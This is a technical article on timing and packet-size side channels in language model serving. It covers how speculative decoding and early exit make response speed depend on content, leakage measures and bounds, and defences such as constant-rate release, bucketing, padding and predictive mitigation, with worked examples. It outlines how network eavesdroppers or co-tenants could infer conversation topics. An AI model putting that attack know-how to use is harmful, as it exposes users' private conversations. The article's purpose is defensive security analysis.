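# Defences that hide timing differences in adaptive language model inference: constant-rate release, aggregation, latency padding and selective disabling

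## How adaptive inference makes response timing depend on content

Adaptive inference techniques let a language model spend less computation on text that is easy to predict and more on text that is hard. Providers use them to make answers faster and cheaper, but they also make the speed of an answer depend on its content. Someone who cannot read an encrypted conversation can still measure how fast the answers arrive. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) showed that this is enough to tell a conversation about medical symptoms from one about programming. To hide the timing differences, the provider must give up some of the time saved or send extra data.

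### Tokens, streaming and encryption

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each run of the model computes the probability of every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The server picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Each run must wait for the previous one to finish, so the basic procedure takes 300 consecutive runs to produce a 300-token answer.

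Most services stream the response, sending each piece while the model is still working on the rest, so the user can read along. The time to first token is the delay between the request and the first piece, and the inter-token latency is the gap between consecutive pieces. The techniques discussed here mainly affect the inter-token latency.

The pieces travel under TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Encryption barely changes the size of the data or when packets leave the server. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) give the encrypted size as the size of the plaintext plus a small constant. In *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current text of the standard, Rescorla (2026) warns of attacks that use the length and timing of encrypted packets, and notes that TLS has no specific defence against them. TLS does let an application pad its records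 or send records that contain only padding, but the application, which here means the language model provider, decides whether and how to do so.

### One round of speculative decoding

A large model generates tokens one at a time, but it can check several candidate tokens in a single run by computing its probabilities for all of their positions. On a lightly loaded server, that run takes hardly longer than a run for one token. Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPEED-Bench* that most of the time goes into moving the model's parameters from memory to the processor, which the server has to do once either way.

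Speculative decoding exploits this. The procedure set out in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) runs as follows when the draft is four tokens long:

1. A small, fast draft model continues the text by four tokens, one at a time.
2. The large model runs once over the text and the whole draft. It computes its own probabilities at five positions: the four drafted ones and the one after them.
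3. The server goes through the draft from the left and keeps each token that passes a comparison with the large model's probabilities. At the first failure it discards that token and everything to its right.
4. The same run of the large model supplies one further token, either a replacement for the rejected one or, if all four passed, the token that follows them.

Each verification step yields between one and five tokens. If the user asks for the numbers from 1 to 50 in order, the draft model predicts nearly every token correctly, and most steps yield five. If the user asks for 50 random numbers, the draft model cannot reliably predict them, and many steps yield only one. The comparison in step 3 uses a random draw designed to give the finished text exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. The quality of the text is therefore the same in both cases, and only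 the timing of its arrival differs.

How much sooner easy text finishes follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each drafted token passes with probability α, independently of the others, and that the draft has γ tokens. The expected yield of a step is then

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α).

*Beneath the Tokens* (2026), a performance study of drafting on graphics processors, converts the yield into a speed-up by dividing it by 1 + γc, where c is the time taken to draft one token relative to one run of the large model. The yield depends on the text, but the divisor does not.

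Abramovich and colleagues measured how many tokens each step yielded on 880 prompts in eleven categories. Each step used three drafted tokens and could yield at most four. Qwen3-Next, which has a built-in drafter, averaged 3.34 tokens per step on programming, 3.13 on mathematics and 2.09 on role-play. Llama 3.3 70B, with a separately trained drafter, averaged 3.00 on programming and 2.04 on role-play.

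Which text is "easy" varies between systems, though. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026), an experiment on 200 prompts, reports acceptance rates of 0.565 for chat and 0.518 for mathematics, making chat slightly easier. Acceptance depends on how well the drafter predicts the large model, and the provider can change that by retraining the drafter. In *AngelSpec* (2026), such retraining raised the average yield from 2.58 to 2.99 tokens, again with three drafted, and most of the gain came at the second and third drafted positions. An observer who has learned a service's timing patterns may therefore have to relearn them after an update.

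### Early exit and layer skipping

A language model is a stack of layers, and every token ordinarily passes through all of them. With early exit, the model stops processing a token at an intermediate layer once the prediction there looks settled. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) describes easy tokens as those whose scores stabilise early in the stack. Layer skipping is similar, but the model can also skip layers in the middle of the stack, not only those at the end.

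Early exit can in theory save much of the computation. If 90% of tokens exit after a quarter of the layers, the average token uses 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.325 of the full computation, which agrees with the 3.1-fold reduction in time that *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) gives for a single request. The same paper adds that today's early-exit models reach such exit rates only at a large loss in quality. Another obstacle is that later tokens need intermediate results from every layer for every earlier token, and a token that exited early has none for the layers it skipped. *River-LLM* (2026) treats these missing results as the method's critical bottleneck.

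The effect of early exit on timing depends on whether the exit layer is fixed for the whole response or varies by token. If each token exits as soon as it is ready, easy tokens have short gaps and hard tokens long ones, so inter-token latency reveals the difficulty of the text. A preset layer shared by every token makes the response uniformly faster, and the gaps between tokens don't reflect difficulty. Speculative decoding produces a different timing pattern, in which several tokens become ready at once.

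### Which optimisations depend on the text

Many methods speed up a model without making its response time depend on content. Carlini and Nasr sorted eleven acceleration methods by whether their running time depends on the data. They confirmed the timing leak by experiment for five methods with public code, and inferred it from the algorithm for three without public code.

| Method | How it saves time | Does timing depend on the text? |
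|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Trains a small model to imitate a large one | No |
| Quantisation | Stores and computes numbers at lower precision | No |
| FlashAttention | Arranges the computation to suit the hardware's memory | No |
| Speculative decoding | Small model drafts, large model checks | Yes, tested |
| SpecInfer | Several small models draft a tree of continuations | Yes, tested |
| Medusa | Extra prediction heads on the model draft tokens | Yes, tested |
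| Lookahead decoding | Drafts from word sequences seen earlier | Yes, tested |
| Consistency language models | Model learns to predict blocks of tokens at once | Yes, tested |
| Speculative streaming | One model both drafts and checks | Yes, inferred |
| Parallel decoding | Refines guesses for many positions together | Yes, inferred |
| Mixture of depths | Skips layers for some tokens | Yes, inferred |

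Seven of the eight data-dependent methods guess several tokens ahead, and the eighth, mixture of depths, skips layers. Some models now have built-in heads for drafting these guesses, including, according to Abramovich and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next, Nemotron-3 and MiMo-V2-Flash. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about attackers who slow models down, also treats data-dependent running time as a separate way that internal state leaks.

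### A running example

The overheads of the defences are easier to compare on one imaginary server. It drafts four tokens at a time, and each step of drafting and verification takes 40 ms, so it runs 25 steps a second. On easy text, a step yields 3 tokens on average, or 75 tokens a second. On hard text, it yields 1.5 on average, or 37.5 a second. A 300-token answer therefore takes 100 steps and 4 seconds if the text is easy, and 200 steps and 8 seconds if it is hard.

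By the formula above, these averages correspond to acceptance probabilities of about 0.74 and 0.34. Single steps then look quite different in the two cases:

| | Easy text | Hard text |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that yield one token | 26% | 66% |
| Steps that yield all five | 30% | 1% |
| Average tokens per step | 3 | 1.5 |
| Tokens per second | 75 | 37.5 |

The numbers are simplified but plausible. Holding the step time fixed is reasonable because, according to Abramovich and colleagues, it depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompt. A two-to-one gap in speed is wider than the 1.6-to-1 gap between programming and role-play on Qwen3-Next, but in April 2024 Carlini and Nasr measured OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answering easy queries twice as fast as hard ones. The weakest assumption is that drafted tokens pass independently of one another. In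 *AngelSpec*, before retraining, the first drafted token passed 80% of the time and the third only 27%, whereas independence would predict 51% for the third.

### Who can observe what

One observer sits on the network path between the user and the model provider. This could be an internet provider, the owner of a compromised router, or somebody on the same wireless network. The observer sees the size and arrival time of every packet in the victim's response, without reading the content or needing to alter any traffic.

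The other observer is a tenant, another customer of the same service, who sees none of the victim's packets and only times their own requests. That can be enough because requests share the hardware. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, studied servers that keep the processed form of earlier prompts in a shared cache and skip that work when the same text recurs. The scheduler on such a server never idles while work waits, so when one request takes less time, every request queued behind it finishes earlier by the same amount. On an otherwise idle server, a cached prompt of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 ms earlier.

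Their measurements cover cached prompts, not speculation. Speculation plausibly leaks in the same way on a full server. In the running example, an easy answer gives up its place after 4 seconds and a hard one after 8, so a waiting request can start 4 seconds sooner behind the easy one. If so, holding back finished tokens hides the timing from the observer on the network but does little against the tenant, because the processor still becomes free at the same moment.

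What the network observer gets comes in three quantities, and a defence may hide one of them while leaving another in plain view.

The most detailed timing signal is the pattern within the stream. It reflects the acceptance pattern, which is the sequence of token counts from successive verification steps, such as 5, 1, 3, 5, 2. If the server sends each token in its own message, a step that yields five tokens produces a burst of five messages and then a pause. The pattern is fairly reproducible. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) recorded it twice for each of 50 medical questions, using lookahead decoding with little randomness in the choice of words. Two recordings of the same question had a cosine similarity of 0.9 to 1, where 1 means the same shape. Recordings of different questions scored between 0.4 and 0.8, and the laboratory attacks rely on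 that difference.

Message size carries the same information when the server sends one message per verification step. The messages then leave every 40 ms, so their timing is uninformative, but a message with five tokens is longer than a message with one. Wei and colleagues found a correlation of 0.747 between packet size and token count. Size is in one respect more useful to an eavesdropper than timing, because network congestion changes arrival times but not sizes.

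If the server pads all those messages to one size, neither the gaps nor the sizes reveal the acceptance pattern any more, but the easy answer still ends after 100 messages and the hard one after 200. This total duration is the coarsest of the three quantities and the hardest to remove. It depends on both difficulty and length, so 4 seconds could mean 300 easy tokens or 150 hard ones. Length can be revealing by itself, even on a server with no adaptive technique. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the number of tokens from the total response time and used it to infer, for instance, the target language of a translation.

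### Four families of defence

Constant-rate release sends one fixed-size message at regular intervals, with filler when no token is ready, so only the response's total duration can still vary. Aggregation sends tokens in groups, after a set number of steps or tokens, which gives an observer a coarser record of the acceptance pattern. Latency padding delays each complete response until the next of a few allowed times, called latency buckets. *Mirage* (2026) similarly delays answers from cached prompts until they look like uncached ones. A provider can also round response lengths up to a few allowed values. Selective disabling turns the optimisation off for sensitive tenants, whose answers on the example server then arrive at about 25 tokens a second whether the text is easy or hard.

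## Theory: how many bits a release schedule can leak

All four families of defence reduce the number of different things an observer might see. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures leaks in bits, uses that number to limit how much the observer can learn. Most of the theory was developed to protect cryptographic keys, and parts of it apply poorly to protecting conversation topics.

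### Four measures of leakage

Let X be the secret and Y the observation. In the running example, X is the kind of text, easy or hard, and Y records only whether one verification step yielded one token or several. A step yields a single token 26% of the time on easy text and 66% of the time on hard text.

Mutual information is the average amount by which the observation reduces uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty, which Doychev sets out in a doctoral thesis on side channels, is Shannon entropy:

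H(X) = −Σ P(x) log2 P(x)

If easy and hard text are equally likely, H(X) is 1 bit. Mutual information is the entropy before the observation minus the average entropy after it:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

If the step yields one token, the probability of hard text rises from 50% to 72%, which leaves 0.86 bits of uncertainty. If it yields several, the probability of easy text rises from 50% to 69%, which leaves 0.90 bits. The weighted average is 0.88 bits, so one step leaks 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bits.

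That figure depends on the mix of texts. If 90% of replies are easy, the observer is fairly sure before looking, and the same step leaks only 0.045 bits. Channel capacity takes the mix that makes the leak largest:

C = max over P(X) of I(X;Y)

Here the worst mix is close to half and half, so the capacity is also 0.12 bits. The capacity is the most the schedule could leak on average, whatever its customers ask, which is usually what a provider wants to know.

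Min-entropy leakage concerns an observer who gets one guess. Before the observation, the best guess succeeds with probability V(X) = max P(x). Afterwards it succeeds with probability V(X|Y) = Σ P(y) max P(x|y), where the sum runs over the possible observations. The leakage is

log2 [ V(X|Y) / V(X) ]

If easy and hard text are equally likely, the observer guesses "hard" after a step that yields one token and "easy" after a step that yields several, and is right 70% of the time instead of 50%. The probability of a correct guess rises by a factor of 1.4, so the leakage is log2(1.4), or about 0.49 bits. If 90% of the text is easy, the leakage is zero, because the best guess is "easy" however many tokens the step yields.

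Total variation distance compares the observations that two particular secrets produce. If their probabilities are P(y) and Q(y), then

TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

For easy and hard text, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.40. An observer who has to tell two equally likely secrets apart succeeds with probability (1 + TV)/2, which again gives 70%. Because the definition doesn't depend on the mix, it is convenient for promises about pairs of topics. For example, to ensure that nobody can distinguish a medical conversation from a programming one more than 51% of the time, the distance must be at most 0.02.

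| One verification step | Half the replies easy | 90% of the replies easy |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.12 bits | 0.045 bits |
| Channel capacity | 0.12 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.49 bits | 0 bits |
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The choice between these measures matters even when the leak is only a few bits. Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, argues that mutual information does not give very satisfactory security guarantees. In a constructed example, two faulty systems each hold a random 24-bit secret. The first always reveals three of the bits, while the second reveals the entire secret one time in eight and nothing otherwise. Both leak 3 bits of mutual information, but an observer has a one in two million chance of guessing the first system's secret and a one in eight chance of guessing the second's. The min-entropy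 leakage is 3 bits for the first system and 21 bits for the second.

Entropy can be a misleading measure of how hard a secret is to guess, as well as of how much leaks. In Doychev's example, a secret takes one particular value half of the time and is otherwise spread evenly over a great many values. If there are a million other values, the entropy is about 11 bits and finding the secret takes about 250,000 guesses on average, yet the first guess is right half the time. Prompts plausibly follow a similar pattern, with a few very common requests and many rare ones.

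As the table shows, min-entropy leakage can be zero even when the observer has learned something, because the observer's best guess stayed the same. *Maximal leakage* avoids this by using the distribution of secrets that leaks the most, as channel capacity does for mutual information. Its formula is log2 Σ max P(y|x), where the maximum is over secrets and the sum is over observations. For the single step, this gives log2(0.66 + 0.74), or 0.49 bits. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) recommends it because the more common measures may fail to bound how much a side channel helps an attacker.

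### The counting bound

Calculating any of these quantities exactly requires the probability of every observation given each secret, which no provider knows for all possible prompts. A cruder bound requires only the number of different values the observation can take. If there are k possible values, the observation leaks at most log2 k bits, whether leakage is measured as mutual information, capacity, min-entropy leakage or maximal leakage.

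For mutual information the proof is one line. The measure is symmetric in X and Y, so

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log2 k,

since k outcomes are most uncertain when they are all equally likely. Capacity is the mutual information for the worst mix, so the same limit holds for it.

The proof for a single guess uses an attacker who can't see the timing, picks one of the k possible observations at random, and proceeds as though it were real. The pick is right one time in k, so this attacker succeeds at least 1/k as often as one who sees the timing. Seeing the timing can therefore improve the chance of success at most k-fold. Doychev uses the same argument for attackers with limited computing power, so the bound also covers secrets protected only by the time a brute-force search would take.

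The easy 300-token reply from the running example needs 100 verification steps. Each step yields between one and five tokens, so there are 5^100 possible acceptance patterns. The ceiling on the leak is therefore 100 × log2 5 = 232 bits, or 2.32 bits a step. An observer who knows that the reply has 300 tokens can rule out most of these patterns, but that lowers the ceiling by only about 5 bits.

Padding individual tokens to one size doesn't reduce the maximum number of bits a release schedule can leak, because the number of tokens stays visible. Wei and colleagues could still identify prompts and responses more than half the time with this padding.

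Aggregation lowers the ceiling by an amount that depends on what triggers a message. If the server sends a message every 20 steps, the five messages leave at fixed intervals of 800 ms, so their timing carries no information. However, each contains between 20 and 100 tokens, and an observer can infer the count from the message's size. With 81 possible counts per message, the ceiling is 5 × log2 81, or about 32 bits.

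If the server instead sends a message every 60 tokens, the observer learns how long each group of 60 took to fill. Filling a group takes between 12 and 60 steps, so the waiting time has 49 possible values between 0.48 and 2.4 seconds, and the leak is at most 5 × log2 49, about 28 bits.

The important difference between the two rules is the fix each one needs, not the 4 bits. A provider that groups by steps can hide the token counts completely by padding every message to the size of 100 tokens, but it then sends 1.7 times as much data for easy text and 3.3 times as much for hard text. A provider that sends groups of 60 tokens has to add delay instead, because the information is in the arrival times, which padding doesn't hide.

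### Why a ceiling is not a measured leak

A reply that can leak 232 bits may leak far less, because some acceptance patterns are much more common than others. If the server picks words with some randomness, part of the pattern is due to chance and reveals nothing about the prompt. The leak is also limited by how much the observer has left to learn. Someone who wants to know which of 50 known questions a patient asked needs at most log2 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, and any other information in the pattern is of no use to them.

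A ceiling protects a secret only if it is lower than the secret's entropy. Grouping by 20 steps lowers the ceiling from 232 bits to 32, but the secret here, whether the text is easy or hard, is only 1 bit. Under the assumptions of the running example, 20 steps yield about 60 tokens on easy text, give or take 7, and about 30 on hard text, give or take 4. An observer can therefore identify the kind of text from the first message alone with about 99% accuracy, so the grouped stream still leaks nearly the whole bit within a second.

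The count also depends on the example's simplifying assumption that every step takes exactly 40 ms. Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the time at which a system sends a packet can in principle encode an unbounded amount of information. Step times on a real server vary with load and prompt length, so the leak from an undefended stream has no firm upper limit. Setting one requires a release rule that restricts messages to a fixed set of times or sizes.

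### Total length

Under constant-rate release, the only timing that varies is when the response ends. If a response can have any length up to 4,096 tokens and the stream ends with it, there are 4,096 possible observations, so the schedule can leak at most 12 bits.

Disabling speculative decoding doesn't remove this leak. The attack in *Time Will Tell* (2024) uses only the number of output tokens, estimated from timing, and works without any optional speed-up.

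Rounding reply lengths up to one of seven allowed values, the powers of two from 64 to 4,096, lowers the maximum leak to log2 7 = 2.8 bits. A 300-token reply then uses as much traffic as 512 tokens, 71% more than it needs, and the traffic for a reply just over an allowed length nearly doubles. If the server streams the reply and puts the filler at the end, the user doesn't wait any longer for the real text, but the filler still uses data and keeps the connection open longer.

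| Release rule | What the observer can read | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Each step's tokens at once | 100 counts from 1 to 5 | 232 bits |
| Every 20 steps | 5 counts from 20 to 100 | 32 bits |
| Every 60 tokens | 5 waiting times from 12 to 60 steps | 28 bits |
| Constant rate, exact length | One length up to 4,096 | 12 bits |
| Constant rate, seven lengths | One of seven lengths | 2.8 bits |

The top three rows concern a 300-token reply generated in 100 steps. The bottom two cover replies of any length up to the maximum and assume the clock is slow enough that a token is always ready.

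A leak of 2.8 bits is small by cryptographic standards. Doychev analysed the choice of countermeasure as a game between defender and attacker, using an implementation of ElGamal encryption, and found cases where a slightly leaky countermeasure beats a leak-free one because it is faster and no less secure in practice. An attacker who learns 3 bits of a 256-bit key still has 253 bits to guess. Conversations lack that margin. If a hospital's chatbot produces long replies for one diagnosis and short replies for another, a single bit may reveal the diagnosis.

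### How leakage adds up over repeated requests

All the ceilings so far are for one reply. An observer who sees n replies, each with k possible observations, could see any of k^n sequences, so the ceiling becomes n log2 k bits. With seven possible lengths, 20 replies can leak up to 56 bits and 1,000 replies up to 2,807. This bound holds for any attacker, including an adaptive one who chooses each request based on earlier results.

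Terauchi and Antonopoulos, in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, show that such an attacker can reach the ceiling. They construct a system that holds an n-bit secret and has only two possible response times, the fewest buckets that can leak anything. The attacker sends a number v, and the system responds quickly or slowly depending on the v-th bit of the secret. After n requests, the attacker knows the whole secret. The attacker doesn't need to be adaptive, because all n requests can be chosen in advance.

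Another example from their paper shows that the protection buckets give depends heavily on the program. A badly written login routine compares a guess with the password bit by bit and stops at the first difference, so its running time reveals how many leading bits were right. An attacker can find a 64-bit password in at most 64 tries. If the system rounds the running time to four equal intervals, each covering 16 bits, the attacker has to search for a whole block of 16 bits at a time, which takes tens of thousands of tries. This is a large improvement, but still far fewer than the 2^64 possibilities that a sound login routine would leave.

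Terauchi and Antonopoulos also give a condition under which bucketing is enough. The timing may depend on the secret but not on anything the attacker supplies, and the system must be secure against someone who sees only its ordinary output. A language model can't satisfy this condition against an attacker who writes prompts, such as a customer probing an application's hidden instructions, because the prompt largely determines the response time. The condition is more realistic for a network eavesdropper, who watches other people's conversations and can't influence what they ask.

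For attackers who don't control the input, there is a much better bound. Köpf and Dürmuth (2009), in *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks*, proposed bucketing for cryptographic software and bounded the total leak after n measurements by

k log2(n + 1).

If the order of the measurements carries no information, the attacker can use only the number of measurements that fell into each bucket. Each of the k counts is between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)^k possible results, and the logarithm of that number is the bound.

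The bound applies under conditions that cryptographic software can meet. Its timing must be deterministic, so that the same input always takes the same time, and it must use *input blinding*, which scrambles each message with a fresh random number before processing and undoes the scrambling afterwards. Blinding makes the processing time independent of the message the attacker chose, so the order of the measurements no longer matters.

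The formula leaves out the constraint that the k tallies must add up to n. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) gives a tighter bound for the same combination of blinding and bucketing, with leakage measured by the chance of guessing the key in one try. The bound is log2 of the binomial coefficient "n + k − 1 choose n", which is the exact number of ways to divide n measurements among k buckets. For the seven reply lengths, the three bounds are as follows.

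| Replies observed | Any attacker, n log2 7 | Tallies only, 7 log2(n + 1) | Tallies that add up to n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 bits | 7 bits | 2.8 bits |
| 20 | 56 bits | 31 bits | 18 bits |
| 1,000 | 2,807 bits | 70 bits | 50 bits |

*An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-Deterministic Timing Behavior*, by Dantas, Gay and colleagues, gives the example of a hypothetical program with a 512-bit key and 512 possible running times. The tighter bound reaches 512 bits after 153 measurements, so it no longer rules out the loss of the entire key. With three buckets, the bound is 14 bits after 153 measurements and reaches 512 bits after about 1.6 × 10^77.

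Prompts cannot be blinded, because the model has to read the actual text. But the counting argument requires only that the measurements be independent of one another once the secret is fixed. That could hold approximately for an eavesdropper who wants to know whether a user has a chronic illness and sees a series of unrelated conversations. It fails within a conversation, because one question leads to the next and the order of long and short replies may reveal information. In that case the provider can rely only on the bound of n log2 k bits.

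Dantas and colleagues built two versions of bucketing for Java programs, one inside the application and one in the operating-system kernel. Neither could release a result exactly at the bucket boundary, only within a short interval after it. An attacker with a precise clock therefore saw many more than k values, so the original guarantee no longer held and the counting bound rose accordingly. The estimated capacity of the channel still fell by 84% in the application version and 78% in the kernel version.

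How much that matters on a language model server depends on what causes the blur. Network jitter unrelated to the content can't add information, however many distinct arrival times it produces. A delay on the server might add information, for instance if the release process wakes up later when the reply has only just finished.

In the same experiment, Dantas and colleagues immediately released results that missed the last bucket, because dropping them might be unacceptable to users. This increases the number of possible observations. A language model provider can handle reply length more easily, by stopping every reply at the maximum, but response time on a busy server has no such natural limit.

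### Predictive mitigation

Buckets require the provider to choose the allowed times in advance. Predictive mitigation, which Askarov, Zhang and Myers introduced in 2010, adjusts the schedule as it goes along and makes the adjustments themselves rare enough to count. It works like this:

1. The system announces a schedule, for example one output every 20 ms, and holds finished outputs until their turn.
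2. As long as an output is ready at every scheduled time, the system keeps to the schedule. An observer who knows the schedule learns nothing new from seeing it followed.
3. If no output is ready when one is due, the prediction was wrong. The system starts a new period, called an epoch, with a slower schedule. In the simplest version it doubles the interval.

The only thing the observer learns is when the wrong predictions occurred, and doubling keeps their number small.

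In the running example, suppose the server waits for four steps and then releases one token every 20 ms, or 50 a second. The model generates easy text at 75 tokens a second, so the server almost never runs out, and the 300-token reply takes about 6.2 seconds instead of 4. It generates hard text at only 37.5 tokens a second, so the server typically uses up its reserve after about half a second and doubles the interval to 40 ms. After that it can't run out again, because each step takes 40 ms and yields at least one token. The hard reply takes nearly 12 seconds instead of 8.

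At most one wrong prediction can occur, at any of the 300 tokens, so there are 301 possible observations, including the case where none occurs. The ceiling is therefore 8.2 bits instead of 232. If the reply's length isn't fixed, it can leak more bits. As with grouping, an observer can still easily tell hard text from easy text, since the slowdown nearly always happens on hard text and hardly ever on easy text.

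If the server returns to the fast schedule at the start of each reply, every reply can leak another 8.2 bits, or more than 8,200 bits over 1,000 replies. If it stays on the slow schedule permanently after its first failure, there is only one moment of failure among 300,000 tokens, so all 1,000 replies together can leak at most 18 bits. From then on, however, the user receives only 25 tokens a second, the speed of a server without speculative decoding.

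On a real server under varying load, no interval is certain to be long enough, and the number of doublings has no fixed limit. It still grows slowly. After N wrong predictions the system has waited through intervals of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(N−1) times the original one. If T is the total time in units of the first interval, then 2^N − 1 ≤ T, so N is at most log2(T + 1). Each wrong prediction happened at one of at most T moments, or never. Multiplying the number of predictions by the bits for each gives a ceiling of

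(log2(T + 1))².

Starting from 20 ms, and counting only whole predictions, this allows about 297 bits after an hour of continuous output and 485 after a day, an increase of less than two-thirds for 24 times the running time. The undefended stream in the example has a ceiling of 58 bits a second, which is 209,000 in an hour and 5 million in a day. The defended bound is this low only because the system slows down whenever a prediction fails. In the worst case, its output becomes unusably slow, because seventeen doublings turn 20 ms into 44 minutes.

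### Why random delay is a weak defence

Adding random delay, which seems simpler than these methods, makes a single observation less informative. But averaging many observations reduces the random variation without removing the timing difference the defender wants to hide.

Suppose the provider sends each reply in one piece after a random extra wait of between 0 and 20 seconds. The easy reply then takes 14 seconds on average and the hard one 18, with a standard deviation of 5.8 seconds in both cases. An observer can infer little from one reply, but the average of n replies has a standard deviation of 5.8/√n. For 33 replies of the same kind, this is about 1 second, so an observer who classifies averages below 16 seconds as easy and those above as hard is right about 98% of the time.

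In general, if the true times differ by Δ and the random delay has standard deviation σ, this degree of certainty takes about (4σ/Δ)² observations. Doubling σ makes the attacker collect four times as many replies, but the attacker will eventually have enough. Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, similarly concluded that input blinding alone slows the leak of a key but eventually reveals all of the information.

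The observer can do better than averaging here by waiting for a reply that arrives in under 8 seconds, because one easy reply in five is that fast and a hard reply never is.

With a fixed target of 8 seconds for both replies, the easy reply waits 4 extra seconds and the hard one not at all. Random delay adds an average of 10 seconds to each, so it slows replies far more and still reveals which one was hard. Repeating the request doesn't help the observer against the fixed target, because every reply takes 8 seconds and averaging them adds no information.

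Random pauses within a stream are weaker still, because one reply contains many of them. If the server adds a random pause averaging 40 ms after every step, the easy reply lasts about 8 seconds and the hard one about 16, while chance variation in these totals is only around half a second. The pauses double the gap between the two replies, and an observer needs only one reply to tell which kind it is. Random size padding has the same defect when the server draws a new amount each time, because the average observed size converges on the true size plus a constant.

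Bucketing gives only limited protection against averaging when reply lengths vary. Suppose replies average 500 tokens on one topic and 520 on another, both with a standard deviation of 100. An observer who sees exact lengths needs about 400 replies to tell the topics apart with 98% confidence. With a bucket boundary at 512, the observer sees only whether each reply fell above or below it. The share above is 45% for one topic and 53% for the other, so about 630 replies are enough to distinguish them with the same confidence. The boundary therefore increases the number of replies the attacker needs by just over half. Only a schedule with a single possible outcome is completely immune. The tally bound implies the same, since it grows without limit for any k above one.

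### What a successful attack establishes

Counting gives an upper bound on how much a schedule leaks, and an attack can give a lower bound. Researchers usually test a defence by training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to guess the secret from the observation. The guess is computed only from the observation, so it cannot contain more information about the secret than the observation does. The schedule therefore leaks at least as much information as the guess contains, apart from sampling error in the test.

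For two equally likely secrets and equal error rates, an accuracy of 70% corresponds to 1 − H(0.7) = 0.12 bits of mutual information, where H(0.7) is the entropy of a 70–30 choice. For m equally likely secrets, an accuracy a corresponds to log2(a × m) bits of min-entropy leakage. If a classifier picks the right one of 50 equally likely prompts 20% of the time, it is ten times as accurate as blind guessing, so the min-entropy leakage is at least 3.3 bits.

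The true leak may be much larger. The single-step observer from the beginning of this section saw only whether a step yielded one token or several, and got 0.12 bits. The exact count, from one to five, leaks 0.21 bits under the same assumptions. A test with the cruder observer would have missed more than 40% of the leak, with no sign of the omission.

If a classifier does no better than chance, the result therefore shows only that this classifier, trained on this much data, could not detect a leak. Someone with a better model, more recordings or a feature the testers overlooked might still detect one.

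## Constant-rate release tested on recorded traffic

The 12-bit ceiling on constant-rate release assumes a clock slow enough that a token is always ready. A faster clock makes the user wait less but reveals more. Most of the evidence on this trade-off comes from calculations of how a fixed rate would have changed recorded traffic from GPT-4o and ordinary web pages.

### The algorithm and its cost on GPT-4o

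The version that Carlini and Nasr propose has one setting, the rate r. The server sends exactly one message every 1/r seconds. If one token is ready, the message contains that token. If none is ready, the server sends an empty message, which wastes bandwidth. If several are ready, it sends one and queues the others, which delays them.

Fixed-rate schemes add a lot of overhead for most kinds of traffic. Carlini and Nasr expected less overhead for language models, because the fastest and slowest responses usually differ by relatively little. They recorded the gaps between packets in GPT-4o's responses in several languages, found few very long gaps, and estimated the overhead of sending messages at different fixed intervals. Sending a message every 10 ms adds almost no delay but increases bandwidth by 50% to 300%. With an 80 ms interval, at least 90% of the messages contain real data, so the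 extra bandwidth stays below 10%, and the delay is 4 to 13 ms per token.

These two estimates are hard to reconcile. If a 10 ms clock increases the number of messages by 50% to 300%, it ticks 1.5 to 4 times per token, so a token must have been ready every 15 to 40 ms. A clock that releases one token every 80 ms would then fall another 40 to 65 ms behind with each token, and a 300-token reply would end 12 to 20 seconds late. A delay of 4 to 13 ms per token fits a service that produces a token every 67 to 76 ms, but on such a service the 10 ms clock would increase the number of messages by about 600%. Perhaps the recorded packets often held several tokens, or empty messages were counted as smaller than full ones. The paper does not explain the calculation. Its figure for the 80 ms clock is therefore a poor guide to the delay that a slow clock would add to a fast service.

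### Fast and slow clocks on the example server

Without a defence, the example server takes 8 seconds to generate a 600-token reply if the text is easy and 16 seconds if it is hard.

A 10 ms clock has 100 slots a second. Easy text fills 75% of them and hard text 37.5%. Up to five tokens become ready at once, but they are sent one at a time. This delays each token by an average of about 20 ms on easy text and 5 ms on hard text, too little for a reader to notice. For a 600-token reply, the server sends 800 messages if the text is easy and 1,600 if it is hard, which is 33% and 167% more than one message per token.

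If full and empty messages look alike, the 10 ms clock makes the stream look perfectly even, and an observer learns nothing from its rhythm. But the stream still lasts 8 seconds for easy text and 16 for hard text, and chance typically shifts these times by less than half a second. An observer who roughly knows the reply's length can therefore tell the two apart almost without error.

If the model generates g tokens a second and the clock has r slots a second, a reply of N tokens ends after about N / min(g, r) seconds. The model's speed therefore affects the end time only if the clock is faster than the model. Otherwise, the end time depends only on N.

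| Clock interval | Easy reply ends | Hard reply ends | Empty messages, easy | Empty messages, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 8 s | 16 s | 200 | 1,000 |
| 20 ms | 12 s | 16 s | almost none | 200 |
| 40 ms | 24 s | 24 s | none | none |
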